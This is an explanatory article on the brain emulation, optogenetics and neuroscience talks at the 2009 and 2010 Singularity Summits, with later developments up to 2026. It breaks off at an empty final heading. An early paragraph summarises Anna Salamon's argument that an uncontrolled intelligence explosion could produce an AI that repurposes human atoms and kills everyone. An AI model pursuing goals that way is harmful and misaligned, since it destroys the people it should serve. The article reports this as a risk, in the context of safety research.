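# Brain emulation and neuroscience talks at the Singularity Summits of 2009 and 2010

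## Which talks about the brain were given at the two summits, and how do we know what was said?

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference about the future of intelligence that ran from 2006 to 2012. The organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On its page *Singularity Summit*, MIRI says it founded the series with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The talks covered subjects from robot cars to life extension, but in 2009 and 2010 much of the programme was about the brain.

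The community around the summits took the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Ronald Bailey, who attended in 2009, wrote in Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* that just as an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon, people today cannot see past the point at which smarter-than-human machines begin to improve themselves. In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, a forecast the science writer Carl Zimmer (2010) quotes in a chapter on the New York summit. Kurzweil's version was more optimistic and ended with people merging with their machines.

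The institute's own staff were concerned with a more alarming prospect, an "intelligence explosion". In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the opening talk of 2009, Anna Salamon argued that once people can build a machine as good as they are at designing technology, that machine can build a better one, perhaps very quickly. She argued that a powerful machine could achieve almost any goal better by using the atoms in people and their surroundings for something else, so an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone. A controlled one could save what people care about. The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

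That worry largely explains why neuroscientists spoke at the summits. A person's brain copied into software would start out with human values, and Bailey reported this as one way to get a friendly AI. Salamon gave much the same reason in a later talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calling such copies "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". Salamon also says, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, that most participants in a workshop at the 2009 summit already thought copied brains would make the arrival of advanced AI safer, though people who sign up for such a workshop are not a representative sample of researchers.

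Michael Vassar, the institute's president, was also interested in improving the brains people already have. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he said that the New York meeting would add mind uploading and brain-machine interfaces to the usual subjects. In the press release for the 2010 summit, reproduced in Andy Miah's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), he announced a shift towards neuroscience and "intelligence amplification", and called this "the other route to the Singularity".

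The 2009 summit met on 3 and 4 October in Kaufmann Hall at the 92nd Street Y in New York, as the Singularity Institute (2009) had announced in July. Bailey put the audience at about 900. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a report for Forbes, put it at more than 800, with weekend tickets at $498. The 2010 summit returned to California and met on 14 and 15 August at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, where the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised a ballroom with 1,100 seats. Enthusiasts had scheduled a satellite meeting at the same hotel for the following two days. The blog post *Singularity Summit in San Francisco, 14-15August* (2010) gives its title as "Advancing Substrate-Independent Minds", meaning minds that could run on something other than a brain.

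### The vocabulary

Bryan Bishop, an attendee, typed notes during Ed Boyden's talk in New York and posted them the same day in reply to Jata (2009), *Singularity Summit*, an online thread for swapping notes. According to the notes, Boyden took the audience through the following steps in how neurons, or nerve cells, send signals. At rest, the inside of a neuron is negatively charged compared with its surroundings. When a signal arrives, channels in the cell's membrane open, positive ions flow in, and the voltage jumps in a spike. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the active cell releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and open channels in the next cell. Zimmer gives the human brain about 100 billion neurons. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

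Whole brain emulation (WBE) means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a software model that behaves essentially as the original did. Zimmer took this definition from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical report behind one of the 2009 talks. The term is older than the report. *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, a web page from shortly before the New York summit, credits Koene with coining it eleven years earlier. The microscopes the speakers had in mind use destructive scanning, which images a preserved brain by slicing it up, so the original does not survive.

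Mind uploading is whole brain emulation done to transfer a particular person's mind to a computer. According to Bishop's notes, Anders Sandberg distinguished the two in his talk, saying that it was about brain emulation and that whether a complete simulation would make a mind was something to test.

### The speakers and their aims

Eleven talks dealt most directly with brains. The titles below follow MIRI's list. The last column groups the talks by why each speaker was interested in the brain; the organisers did not group them this way.

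| Year | Speaker and post | Talk | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Anders Sandberg, research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Technical roadmap for whole brain emulation | Copy a brain |
| 2009 | Randal Koene, director of neuroengineering, Fatronik-Tecnalia, Spain | The time is now: as a species we need whole brain emulation | Copy a brain |
| 2009 | Ed Boyden, assistant professor, MIT | Synthetic neurobiology: optically engineering the brain to augment its function | Repair or augment |
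| 2009 | Stuart Hameroff, anaesthesiologist, University of Arizona | Neural substrates of consciousness and the "conscious pilot" model | Learn its principles |
| 2009 | Gary Marcus, professor of psychology, New York University | The fallibility and improvability of the human mind | Repair or augment |
| 2010 | Terry Sejnowski, head of the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory, Salk Institute | Reverse-engineering brains is within reach | Learn its principles |
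| 2010 | Dennis Bray, biologist, University of Cambridge | What cells can do that robots can't | Learn its principles (as a sceptic) |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, neuroscientist, University College London | Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI | Learn its principles |
| 2010 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | The mind and how to build one | Learn its principles |
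| 2010 | Brian Litt, neurologist, University of Pennsylvania | The past, present and future of brain machine interfaces | Repair or augment |
| 2010 | Mandayam Srinivasan, engineer, MIT | Enhancing our bodies and evolving our brains | Repair or augment |

According to Bishop's notes, Sandberg described copying a brain as "engineering without understanding of what's going on", meaning that if the model includes the right parts at the right level of detail, nobody has to know what memory or intelligence is. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, the blogger Razib Khan (2009) wrote that the field was "a bit more brute force" than he had expected. Koene wanted the same machinery as Sandberg but was open about wanting it for mind uploading.

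Reverse-engineering the brain means working out the principles by which brains compute, so that machines can use them. It doesn't require dissecting any particular brain. This was Sejnowski's subject. Hassabis and Kurzweil wanted the principles as a guide to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do all the intellectual tasks people can. Bray objected, doubting that anyone understood even a single cell well enough.

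Hameroff's talk is harder to classify. It offered a theory of how brains produce consciousness, with electrical rhythms of 30 to 90 cycles a second as its best marker. A live blog of the summit in the political journal The New Atlantis (2009) recorded Hameroff's estimate that the brain performs 10²⁵ operations a second, based on activity in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells. Jata recorded Sandberg's requirement for a human brain as 100 teraflops, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. Emulation would need a computer a hundred billion times faster if Hameroff's figure were right. The blogger objected that a brain has no fixed unit of "operation" to count, an objection that applies to both figures.

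Repairing or augmenting a living brain requires a way to reach the relevant cells, but not a full map or theory of the brain. Boyden's tool was optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch them on or off. Marcus, who had no laboratory device to show, argued that people retrieve memories through cues and associations rather than from a fixed address, so memory fails in predictable ways and is a good place to start improving the mind. He told Zimmer a few days later that the improvement might be an implant, like an onboard iPhone, once scientists could read the brain's signals well enough to connect one.

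The programme mixed these aims, and the institute's publicity sometimes confused them. The 2010 press release introduced Sejnowski as someone who thinks we are "just ten years away from being able to upload ourselves". But the title of Sejnowski's talk was about reverse-engineering, and so was an article from the same year. In it, Sejnowski (2010) wrote that some people expected a first wave of results within the decade and that this was "increasingly plausible". A publicist seems to have added the uploading, which turned a forecast about learning how brains compute into one about copying people.

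### The surviving record

The organisers filmed the talks, and most of the New York videos were online by 10 November 2009, according to The New Atlantis. MIRI now lists an audio file for each of the eleven talks in the table. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index on the web forum LessWrong, includes a session missing from MIRI's list, a debate between Sejnowski and Bray called "Will we soon realistically emulate biological systems?" Bray also gave a solo talk, so he appears under two titles.

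The fullest eyewitness report of the debate, on the website SmartData Collective and apparently by the journalist Stephen Baker, may well present parts of the solo talks as debate. It describes Bray spending half an hour, the length of a lecture, on the workings of one cell, and Sejnowski showing a simulation set to the music of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

MIRI offers a transcript of only one of the eleven brain talks, Hassabis's. In the comments under the LessWrong index, a volunteer reported finishing transcripts of Sandberg's, Koene's and Hameroff's talks by 30 January 2012, but MIRI's page has none of them. A volunteer's transcript might not have been word for word, since another commenter had reworded a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cutting it to about a third of its length. The written record of most of the brain talks, including Koene's and the Sejnowski–Bray debate, is second-hand.

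Bishop's notes are the closest to the speakers' words, but they contain many errors, such as "entabodies" for antibodies and "elliptic tissue" for what must have been epileptic tissue. The notes on Sandberg stop before the talk reaches computing power, and those on Boyden begin partway through. Other witnesses sometimes recorded numbers that Bishop missed. Bishop wrote that Sandberg wanted a scanning resolution of "five times times five", while Jata wrote 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres and Zimmer remembered "a few nanometers". The three accounts are consistent enough to trust Jata's figure.

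*Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) recommended Ari N. Schulman, the New Atlantis blogger, as a counterweight to "gee whiz futurism". Schulman's hostile post is the longest written account of Koene's talk. Schulman dismissed part of the argument as "yay-Matrix boilerplate" and at one point admitted to having perhaps missed something. A commenter said the post left out part of one of Koene's answers, namely that an experimenter can undo any damage an experiment does to an emulation. The post therefore gives the order of Koene's points fairly well but is a poor guide to their strength. Schulman's verdict on Sandberg, a "hodgepodge", deserves even less weight because Schulman admitted to setting up a laptop at the time. Both Schulman and the friendlier Bishop complained that Boyden talked too fast.

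Bailey and Zimmer were better placed to report the talks because they were professional reporters and weren't blogging during them. Bailey published within days. Zimmer's chapter appeared on Scientific American's website in December 2010, after he had visited and telephoned scientists who had not been on the programme. But they differ on how soon Sandberg expected an emulated human brain. Bailey says in 20 years, while Zimmer says in "a matter of a few decades".

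Another reporter seems to have misheard Sandberg. In an extract that Andy Ross edited for the web page *Singularity Summit 2009*, Stuart Fox of Popular Science wrote that Sandberg thought engineers had to base their first attempts at AI on the human brain. Bailey and Bishop both wrote that he described a race, in which uploads arrive only if AI built by other means does not arrive first. Their version is more likely because two independent notes support it, and it fits the schedule of that Saturday morning. According to *Conference sessions* (2009), an attendee's copy of the programme, Sandberg spoke at 9:35 and Koene at 10:00, and at 10:25 Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee argued that the technology for AGI was coming together.

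## When did the 2009 speakers expect a human brain to be emulated, and on what grounds?

Bailey's report of Sandberg's talk put human emulation 20 years away, in about 2029, while Zimmer's put it a "few decades" away. Zimmer's version is closer to the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons captures enough detail. Bailey may still have heard correctly, since some of the roadmap's dates for the necessary computers fall before 2029.

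Bailey, Zimmer, Jata and Schulman all reported Koene's talk, but none recorded a predicted date for emulation. The web page for a video interview from before the summit, *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, lists the timeline among the subjects but gives no year. In a Moscow lecture, *Whole Brain Emulation Within Our Lifetime*, Koene (2012) gave no estimate more specific than the one in the title.

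### From dead tissue to a running model

Sandberg's plan has four steps: scan a preserved brain, work out from the images what is in it, build a model, and run the model on a computer. The scanning resolution, 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, came from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and a microscope has to pick out details about a tenth of that size to follow them through the tissue. A 1.4-litre brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At one byte per block, the scan would take up roughly a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes.

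Jata noted Sandberg's remark that existing machines could beat this resolution. Electron microscopes could do so on tiny samples of tissue, but they recorded at most about a million blocks a second, so one microscope would have needed some 35 million years to image a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed using a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each and imaging only a tenth of the tissue at full resolution, which would take under four years. They thought such microscopes might exist within ten years.

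According to Bishop's notes, Sandberg's favourite instrument was the knife-edge scanning microscope at Texas A&M University, which shaves a block of tissue with a diamond knife and photographs each shaving as it comes off. It could scan a mouse brain in about a hundred hours, but it used light, and its resolution of 300 nanometres was too coarse to show how neurons connect. No other machine in 2009 was both fast enough and sharp enough either.

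Reading the images was further behind. People traced cell membranes by hand at one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so a whole brain would take more than a hundred billion years of work. Sandberg hoped software would take over. The software would also have to determine from each synapse's appearance whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how strongly. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this as a major unresolved problem, and it still is.

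The third step turns the traced cells into equations. A compartment model divides each neuron into short sections, treats each section as a small electrical circuit, and calculates how the voltage in one affects its neighbours. Sandberg told the audience that good models of this kind already existed. To run for long, the model would also need a simulated body and surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to use a small fraction of the computing power.

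### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that builders can emulate a brain without a theory of thought if they have a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others. For example, if neurons firing in rhythm bind separate features into one concept, a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythm even if no one has noticed that it matters. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded, though, that deciding which parts belong on the list and how to tell whether the model works takes some understanding. Sandberg's phrase on stage, "engineering without understanding", is a little stronger than his published position.

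Deciding which parts belong on the list is difficult, and Sandberg approached it through an analogy with gas. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule because the molecules' motions average out, which physicists call scale separation. If the brain has a scale below which the details average out in the same way, a model can omit those details. Computers have such a scale, so a programmer can emulate an old machine without simulating the currents in its chips. A model of turbulent water, which has no such scale, gets the large eddies wrong if it leaves out the small ones.

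Nobody knew which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. So a model probably can't ignore single neurons, but the experiment doesn't show whether it can ignore single molecules. Sandberg told the audience that he was rather optimistic but that this was still an unresolved scientific question. To resolve it, researchers would have to model small nervous systems at several levels of detail and see which details make a difference. If no suitable scale exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Bray raised related doubts at the next summit about modelling even one cell.

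If Hameroff's theory is right, an emulation would need much finer detail, down to quantum effects inside microtubules. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out that if each of the brain's 10¹⁶ or so microtubules stored a single quantum bit, no ordinary computer could emulate the system. The physicist Max Tegmark had calculated that quantum states in microtubules would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times too fast to affect the signals between neurons. Hameroff and others answered that something might protect the states. In their 2008 reply to the theory, Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects play an important part in intelligence or consciousness. They added that if single cells had so much computing power, it would be odd for animals to spend so much energy on large brains. On this evidence, the burden of proof is on Hameroff. On stage, Sandberg said only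 that "hopefully" nobody would have to deal with quantum states.

### The computing estimates

The estimated date depends largely on the emulation's level of detail. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, whose thirteen listed participants included Koene, most people favoured levels 4 to 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for these levels and for a model that follows every molecule. The last column shows when they expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power to run each model in real time. The earlier year is based on the trend in supercomputers and the later one on the trend in ordinary computers.

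| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' spikes and connections (level 4) | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Also ion channels, currents and voltages (level 5) | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals (level 6) | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| Every molecule (level 10) | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

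A project with a billion dollars could have its computer 11 to 19 years sooner. For level 5, that means between 2022 and 2049, which is probably where "before mid-century" comes from. Bailey's 2029 falls inside this range. But these dates are for the processors alone, so a brain could be emulated by then only if the scanning and the neuroscience were also ready.

The "100 teraflops" in Jata's notes is most likely the computing power needed to simulate a human body. Jata's full line is "For human realism: 100tflops", and Sandberg and Bostrom give about a hundred teraflops for simulating a body, muscles included. The figure equals 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is too low for a brain at any of these levels. It is ten thousand times too low for level 4 and a hundred million times too low for level 5. The roboticist Hans Moravec's older estimate for the brain is also 10¹⁴, but it is for a coarser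 level than most of the workshop thought sufficient.

The record simulation that Sandberg cited offers a rough check on the larger numbers. Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology had modelled 22 million neurons joined by 11 billion synapses. A human brain has about 4,500 times as many neurons, so Zimmer's "several hundred times" is too low. It has about 90,000 times as many synapses, on the roadmap's assumption of 10¹⁵, and this difference matters more because synapses account for most of the computing. The simulation took 99 minutes to calculate one second of activity. Scaling it up to a whole brain in real time would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations a second, close to the 10²² in the table. The arithmetic for level 5 therefore seems sound, though level 5 may not be the right level.

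### Koene's case for leaving the body

In *Singularity Summit 2009*, Khan called Koene's talk the "ought" to Sandberg's "is". Koene started from suffering, death and the risk of human extinction. Anti-ageing medicine might lengthen lives, but people would still have accidents, compete for scarce resources, depend on an environment that can change, and be limited by their intelligence. Schulman, live-blogging for The New Atlantis, reported that Koene compared fighting biological decline to "a game of whack-a-mole", in which each cure leaves other symptoms of the same underlying problem.

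Koene then distinguished biological death from what cryonicists call information-theoretic death, the loss of the information that makes up a person. If the information survives, somebody can copy it, store it in several places and run it on something other than a brain. Koene concluded that minds must stop depending solely on the brain.

Backups would protect a person against accidents. The argument from scarce resources is weaker, because an emulation needs hardware and electricity. As Zimmer put it, an uploaded life lasts only as long as there are server farms and solar power. Khan was not convinced that emulation deserved the effort more than piecemeal improvements to existing brains.

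By 2012 Koene was describing life extension and substrate independence as two valuable strategies, and spending more time on method. He set out four requirements: choose a level of detail and test it, map the connections, measure how each element behaves, and build a platform to run the result. Measuring each element is more demanding than what Sandberg planned, since he hoped to infer how cells behave from their appearance.

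Koene also had medical uses in mind, for which even a generic human brain would do. Researchers could try out drugs for depression or Parkinson's disease on an emulation, or test designs for brain implants before putting them into anyone. An audience member asked why emulated people should not have the same right as other humans to be left out of experiments. Koene saw no reason why they shouldn't, and the audience applauded. Schulman pointed out that if an emulation has the same moral standing as a patient, it is hard to see what anyone gains by experimenting on the emulation instead.

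Koene had two answers. The first, supplied by Schulman's commenter, was that damage to an emulation can be undone. The second, in Jata's notes, was that emulated minds would get the chance to give informed consent. Consent is the better answer, because restoring an emulation to an earlier state does not cancel what it went through in the meantime. Requiring consent would also put researchers under much the same rules as in trials on people, with the advantage that a failed treatment need not be permanent.

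### Would the copy be the same person?

Since the scanning destroys the brain, anyone hoping to survive it has to believe the copy will be them. Khan wrote that questions about consciousness and continuity kept coming up after both talks, though he thought continuity was an illusion and not worth worrying about. Koene was more accommodating. According to Bailey, he suggested that molecular machines might replace a living brain bit by bit, so that the person would not stop existing at any point in the process.

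In his talk, the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He saw no reason why it couldn't be conscious, since he found no difference in principle between neurons and silicon. He also argued that a person can't be a particular set of atoms, because neurons constantly break down and rebuild their molecules. According to Bailey, Chalmers held that identity would carry over if the upload had the same functional organisation as the original. He still thought it safest to upload gradually, "neuron by neuron, staying conscious throughout", in the words Zimmer quotes.

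For people who die first, Chalmers imagined a very capable AI reconstructing them from videos, articles and even restaurant receipts. He was less sure that the result would be the same person, but he drew a hopeful comparison with sleep, in which people lose consciousness every night. If each morning is a bit like the start of a new person, ordinary survival already involves such gaps.

The comparison with sleep is incomplete because a sleeper wakes up in the same brain, while a copy could in principle exist alongside the original. A reader of Koene's Moscow lecture objected for this reason that copying would not extend the original's life, and asked why anyone would bother. Gradual replacement avoids the problem in practice because it never produces two people at once, but it does not settle which of two identical copies would be the original if someone made them.

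Sandberg kept out of this argument. He and Bostrom treated creating an emulation with a particular person's memories and skills as a separate achievement from that person's survival, and did not try to say how to achieve survival. Sandberg told the New York audience that he would not be the first to volunteer.

### Sporns's objection and the state of the field in 2025

Zimmer telephoned Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, for a second opinion. "This is not going to happen," Sporns said. His group had mapped the long fibres joining 1,000 regions of the human brain, and when they simulated this network at rest, it produced waves of activity similar to those in real brains. He expected such models to improve but thought it ridiculous to expect them to capture an individual's mind. He thought they would instead reveal the rules that a network has to follow to think. Engineers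 could then use those rules to make machines with mental processes like ours, as they use physics to build aeroplanes. IBM had a military contract for a robot with about 100 million artificial neurons that would perform like a cat, and Sporns said it would be built.

Zimmer doesn't report Sporns's reasons for thinking uploading is impossible. A model that treats each region as one unit leaves out the individual connections where most neuroscientists think memories are stored, so Sporns's experience with it is little evidence about the neuron-by-neuron copy Sandberg had in mind. Still, his forecast has been more accurate so far than Bailey's prediction of 2029.

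In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still included a validated emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, among its goals for the field.

Mapping has gone best. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986 and now have several complete connectomes of adult fruit flies. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and traced the cells with software, though people were still correcting the results in September 2025. AI has largely provided the tracing software that Sandberg hoped for, and has helped cut the cost per neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the 100 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian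 neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Simulations are less advanced than their size suggests. Computers have run networks approaching the size of the human brain, but these used simplified neurons, and no one has a human connectome to copy the wiring from. Models of the worm, connected to simulated bodies, reproduce some specific behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. In mice, researchers can record from about a million neurons of the cortex at once, but they still need a cheaper way to map a whole mammalian brain.

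The main thing missing is data on how the mapped cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal, and that researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same individual. Most maps also lack the molecular information that would help fill the gap, and most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold the field back. The hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of moving data between processors. The question of which biological details an emulation needs is as open as it was in 2009.

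Neuroscientists now give much later dates than Sandberg did. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation was about 40%. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists contacted replied, so the medians may not represent the field. The human date is especially uncertain because it is a century away. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience, and neuroscientists are not especially well placed to predict when that will happen.

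## What did the laboratory scientists say could be done with brains and cells?

In New York, Ed Boyden talked about controlling neurons in living animals, which his laboratory at MIT was already doing. None of the accounts of his talk gives a date for emulating a brain. According to Bishop's notes, he began by saying that antidepressants and epilepsy drugs reach the entire brain, so they act on healthy circuits as well as the ones causing the illness. Electrodes are more local, but as Zimmer explains, their pulses hit any neurons nearby. Boyden wanted to act on one type of cell without affecting its neighbours.

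### Switching neurons on and off with light

The "on" switch comes from *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga that swims towards light. Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) describes how Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel traced this ability to proteins they named channelrhodopsins. Blue light opens a channel through the protein, and ions flow into the cell. In a neuron, this inflow should set off a spike.

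To get the protein into a neuron, researchers put the algal gene into a harmless virus and inject it into the tissue. The virus carries the gene into the cells it infects, and the cells use the gene to build the channel. The virus enters many kinds of cell, so researchers attach to the gene a stretch of DNA that only one kind of neuron switches on. The other cells carry the gene but never use it. In an experiment published in 2005, rat neurons treated this way fired in response to blue flashes with millisecond precision. Boyden told Zimmer that it worked "almost on the first try".

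Zimmer credits that experiment to Boyden and his colleagues, while Xinhua credits Karl Deisseroth's team at Stanford. Both are right, since Boyden was the paper's first author and Deisseroth its senior author. According to the Nobel Assembly's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026), the prize for optogenetics went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel, but not to Boyden. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize.

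Silencing a neuron takes a different protein. Halorhodopsin, from a salt-loving microbe, is a pump that uses light to push negative chloride ions into the cell. This makes the inside more negative, further from the voltage at which the neuron fires. But the effect was weak, because a pump moves only about one ion for each photon it absorbs, while an open channel lets many through. Boyden's group searched the genomes of other organisms for stronger pumps and found one that, according to Bishop's notes, removed 99.9% of a neuron's spikes. This was probably Arch, which pushes positive protons out of the cell and which the group described in *Nature* three months later. Boyden also showed two groups of cells that responded to different colours. Blue light silenced one of the groups, but red light did not. An experimenter could therefore turn off each group separately and see what the animal could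 no longer do.

### From blind mice to "brain coprocessors"

Boyden's most striking result was in mice that were blind from birth because of mutations in the light receptors of their retinas. He and Alan Horsager of the University of Southern California gave the gene for a light-sensitive channel to other retinal cells that still had a working connection to the brain. They then put the mice in a small pool with a maze of barriers and a lit platform where a mouse could climb out. Untreated blind mice swam at random. Zimmer reports that treated mice found the platform far more often than chance and almost as often as mice with normal sight. Because a mouse could succeed by swimming towards the brighter side, the result is good evidence that the treated mice could detect light, but not that they could make out shapes. Boyden and his colleagues had founded a company, Eos Neuroscience, to try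 the treatment in people.

The virus had to be safe for that to happen. According to Bishop's notes, Boyden said that more than 600 people had received adeno-associated viruses, the kind he used, "without a single adverse problem". Zimmer gives the same number but adds that some of the genes the viruses delivered had produced unintended side effects. The two statements are compatible if Boyden meant the virus alone, but a patient receives the virus and the gene together, so Zimmer's is more useful. Later trials have given more reason for caution. Four boys died in a trial of a gene therapy for a muscle disease that used very large doses of such a virus in the bloodstream. An injection into the eye or a small part of the brain needs a much smaller dose.

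The algal protein posed a separate risk because the immune system might attack cells that made it. Boyden's group looked for antibodies against it in the blood of treated animals and had seen no harm so far. Neurons in monkeys kept responding to light over many months.

Visible light doesn't travel far through brain tissue, so reaching deep neurons requires an implant. Boyden showed a device eight or nine millimetres across with optical fibres that could light about two dozen places independently, and he thought later versions might control hundreds or thousands. Zimmer, who saw one in the laboratory, compared it to a miniature glass pipe organ. The group had also built an injector that delivered the virus to three points at once, so each fibre would have light-sensitive cells beneath it. They were testing the fibres in animals that had learned to fear a tone because it came with a shock.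 The notes are garbled here, but they seem to describe light in the prefrontal cortex helping the animals lose the fear when the tone came without the shock.

Boyden said this work was heading towards "brain coprocessors", devices that would read a brain's activity, compute a response and deliver it back to the brain. Unlike a simple stimulator, which sends the same pulses whatever the brain is doing, a coprocessor for epilepsy would detect the first signs of a seizure and then silence the cells involved. In 2013 American regulators approved an implant that does much the same thing with electrodes, so the idea was sound, though its first medical use did not need optogenetics.

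The New Atlantis reported Boyden saying that most treatments for brain disorders could easily be used to enhance healthy people. Someone in the audience asked what would happen if tyrants got the enhancements first, and whether it would be better to work on people's characters. Boyden answered that the brain is an integrated system, so improving one thing improves everything. This was a poor answer, because improving a tyrant's mood and memory wouldn't stop him from being a tyrant. Boyden was more careful with Zimmer, saying that invasive techniques "won't be used for augmentation for a long time to come", though he noted that laser eye surgery had gone from daring to routine in forty years.

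### Optogenetics and brain mapping since the talk

Boyden was right to start with blindness, because the retina is easy to inject and light reaches it without an implant. In 2021 a team led by José-Alain Sahel and Botond Roska reported partial recovery of vision in one blind man. The Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology Basel (IOB), where Roska works, announced results from ten patients in *Optogenetic therapy shows safe step forward in vision restoration* (2026). All ten had advanced retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light receptors. The treatment makes the surviving retinal ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain, respond to light. Patients wear goggles that project a suitable image onto these cells.

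The trial mainly tested safety, and the treatment was safe in all ten patients. Six became meaningfully more sensitive to light, and several got better at finding objects or doorways or following a line while wearing the goggles. Nobody regained normal sight. Patients who trained more with the goggles tended to do better, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But IOB also reports visual signals in recordings from the patients' brains, which are harder to explain by practice alone. In September Nanoscope Therapeutics (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted for review, but not approved, its application to license another optogenetic treatment for the same disease.

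Boyden's later work is also relevant to Sandberg's scanning problem. *Scalable Neuroscience*, a 2012 overview, describes his use of robots to insert probes with many recording sites along their length, which record neurons throughout a volume of tissue instead of in a flat layer. In 2015 he and his students Fei Chen and Paul Tillberg introduced expansion microscopy. They soaked preserved brain tissue in the absorbent material used in nappies, then added water, which made the tissue swell about four and a half times in every direction. This separated details that had been too close together for a light microscope to distinguish. Repeating the process gave about twentyfold expansion and a resolution of roughly 25 nanometres.

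That is coarser than the 5 nanometres Sandberg asked for, but light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes and can show which molecules are present, which most connectomes don't show. In 2025 a group in Austria, working with Google, used a related method to trace connections between neurons in mouse cortex with a light microscope. The one brain-mapping advance that might have surprised Sandberg came partly from a speaker who had not talked about emulation.

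### Sejnowski's bee

Terry Sejnowski told the San Francisco audience that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. His best example of reverse-engineering was a single honeybee neuron that fires when the bee tastes sugar. In 1993 the German biologist Martin Hammer let bees smell a scent and then stimulated this neuron instead of giving them sugar. The bees learned to stick out their tongues at the scent, as they would have if sugar had followed it. After training, the neuron also fired in response to the scent.

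A method from computer science called temporal-difference learning explains this behaviour. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation, and it corrects the estimate whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than expected:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the reward the learner expects from its current situation s, r is the reward it gets on moving to the next situation s′, and V(s′) is the reward it expects from s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the learner updates its expectations. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

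Suppose a bee sees a blue flower, from which it expects a reward of 0.2, and then smells a scent it already associates with nectar and values at 0.8. It hasn't tasted anything yet, so r is 0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. The bee's estimate for the blue flower rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46, so it has learned something about the colour before getting any nectar. Over many visits, the expectation moves back from the sugar to the earliest reliable sign of it.

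In 1995 Sejnowski, Read Montague and Peter Dayan built a model bee in which one neuron signalled this error. It chose between flowers much as real bees do, preferring those with a steady supply of nectar to those with a variable one. The same equation later accounted for the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The example supports Sejnowski's view that a brain can use a principle simple enough to write in one line, and that people can understand the principle without mapping the brain. It is weaker support for studying neurons to invent new algorithms, because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed temporal-difference learning from psychologists' theories of animal learning in the 1980s, before Hammer's experiment.

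### The five-year forecast

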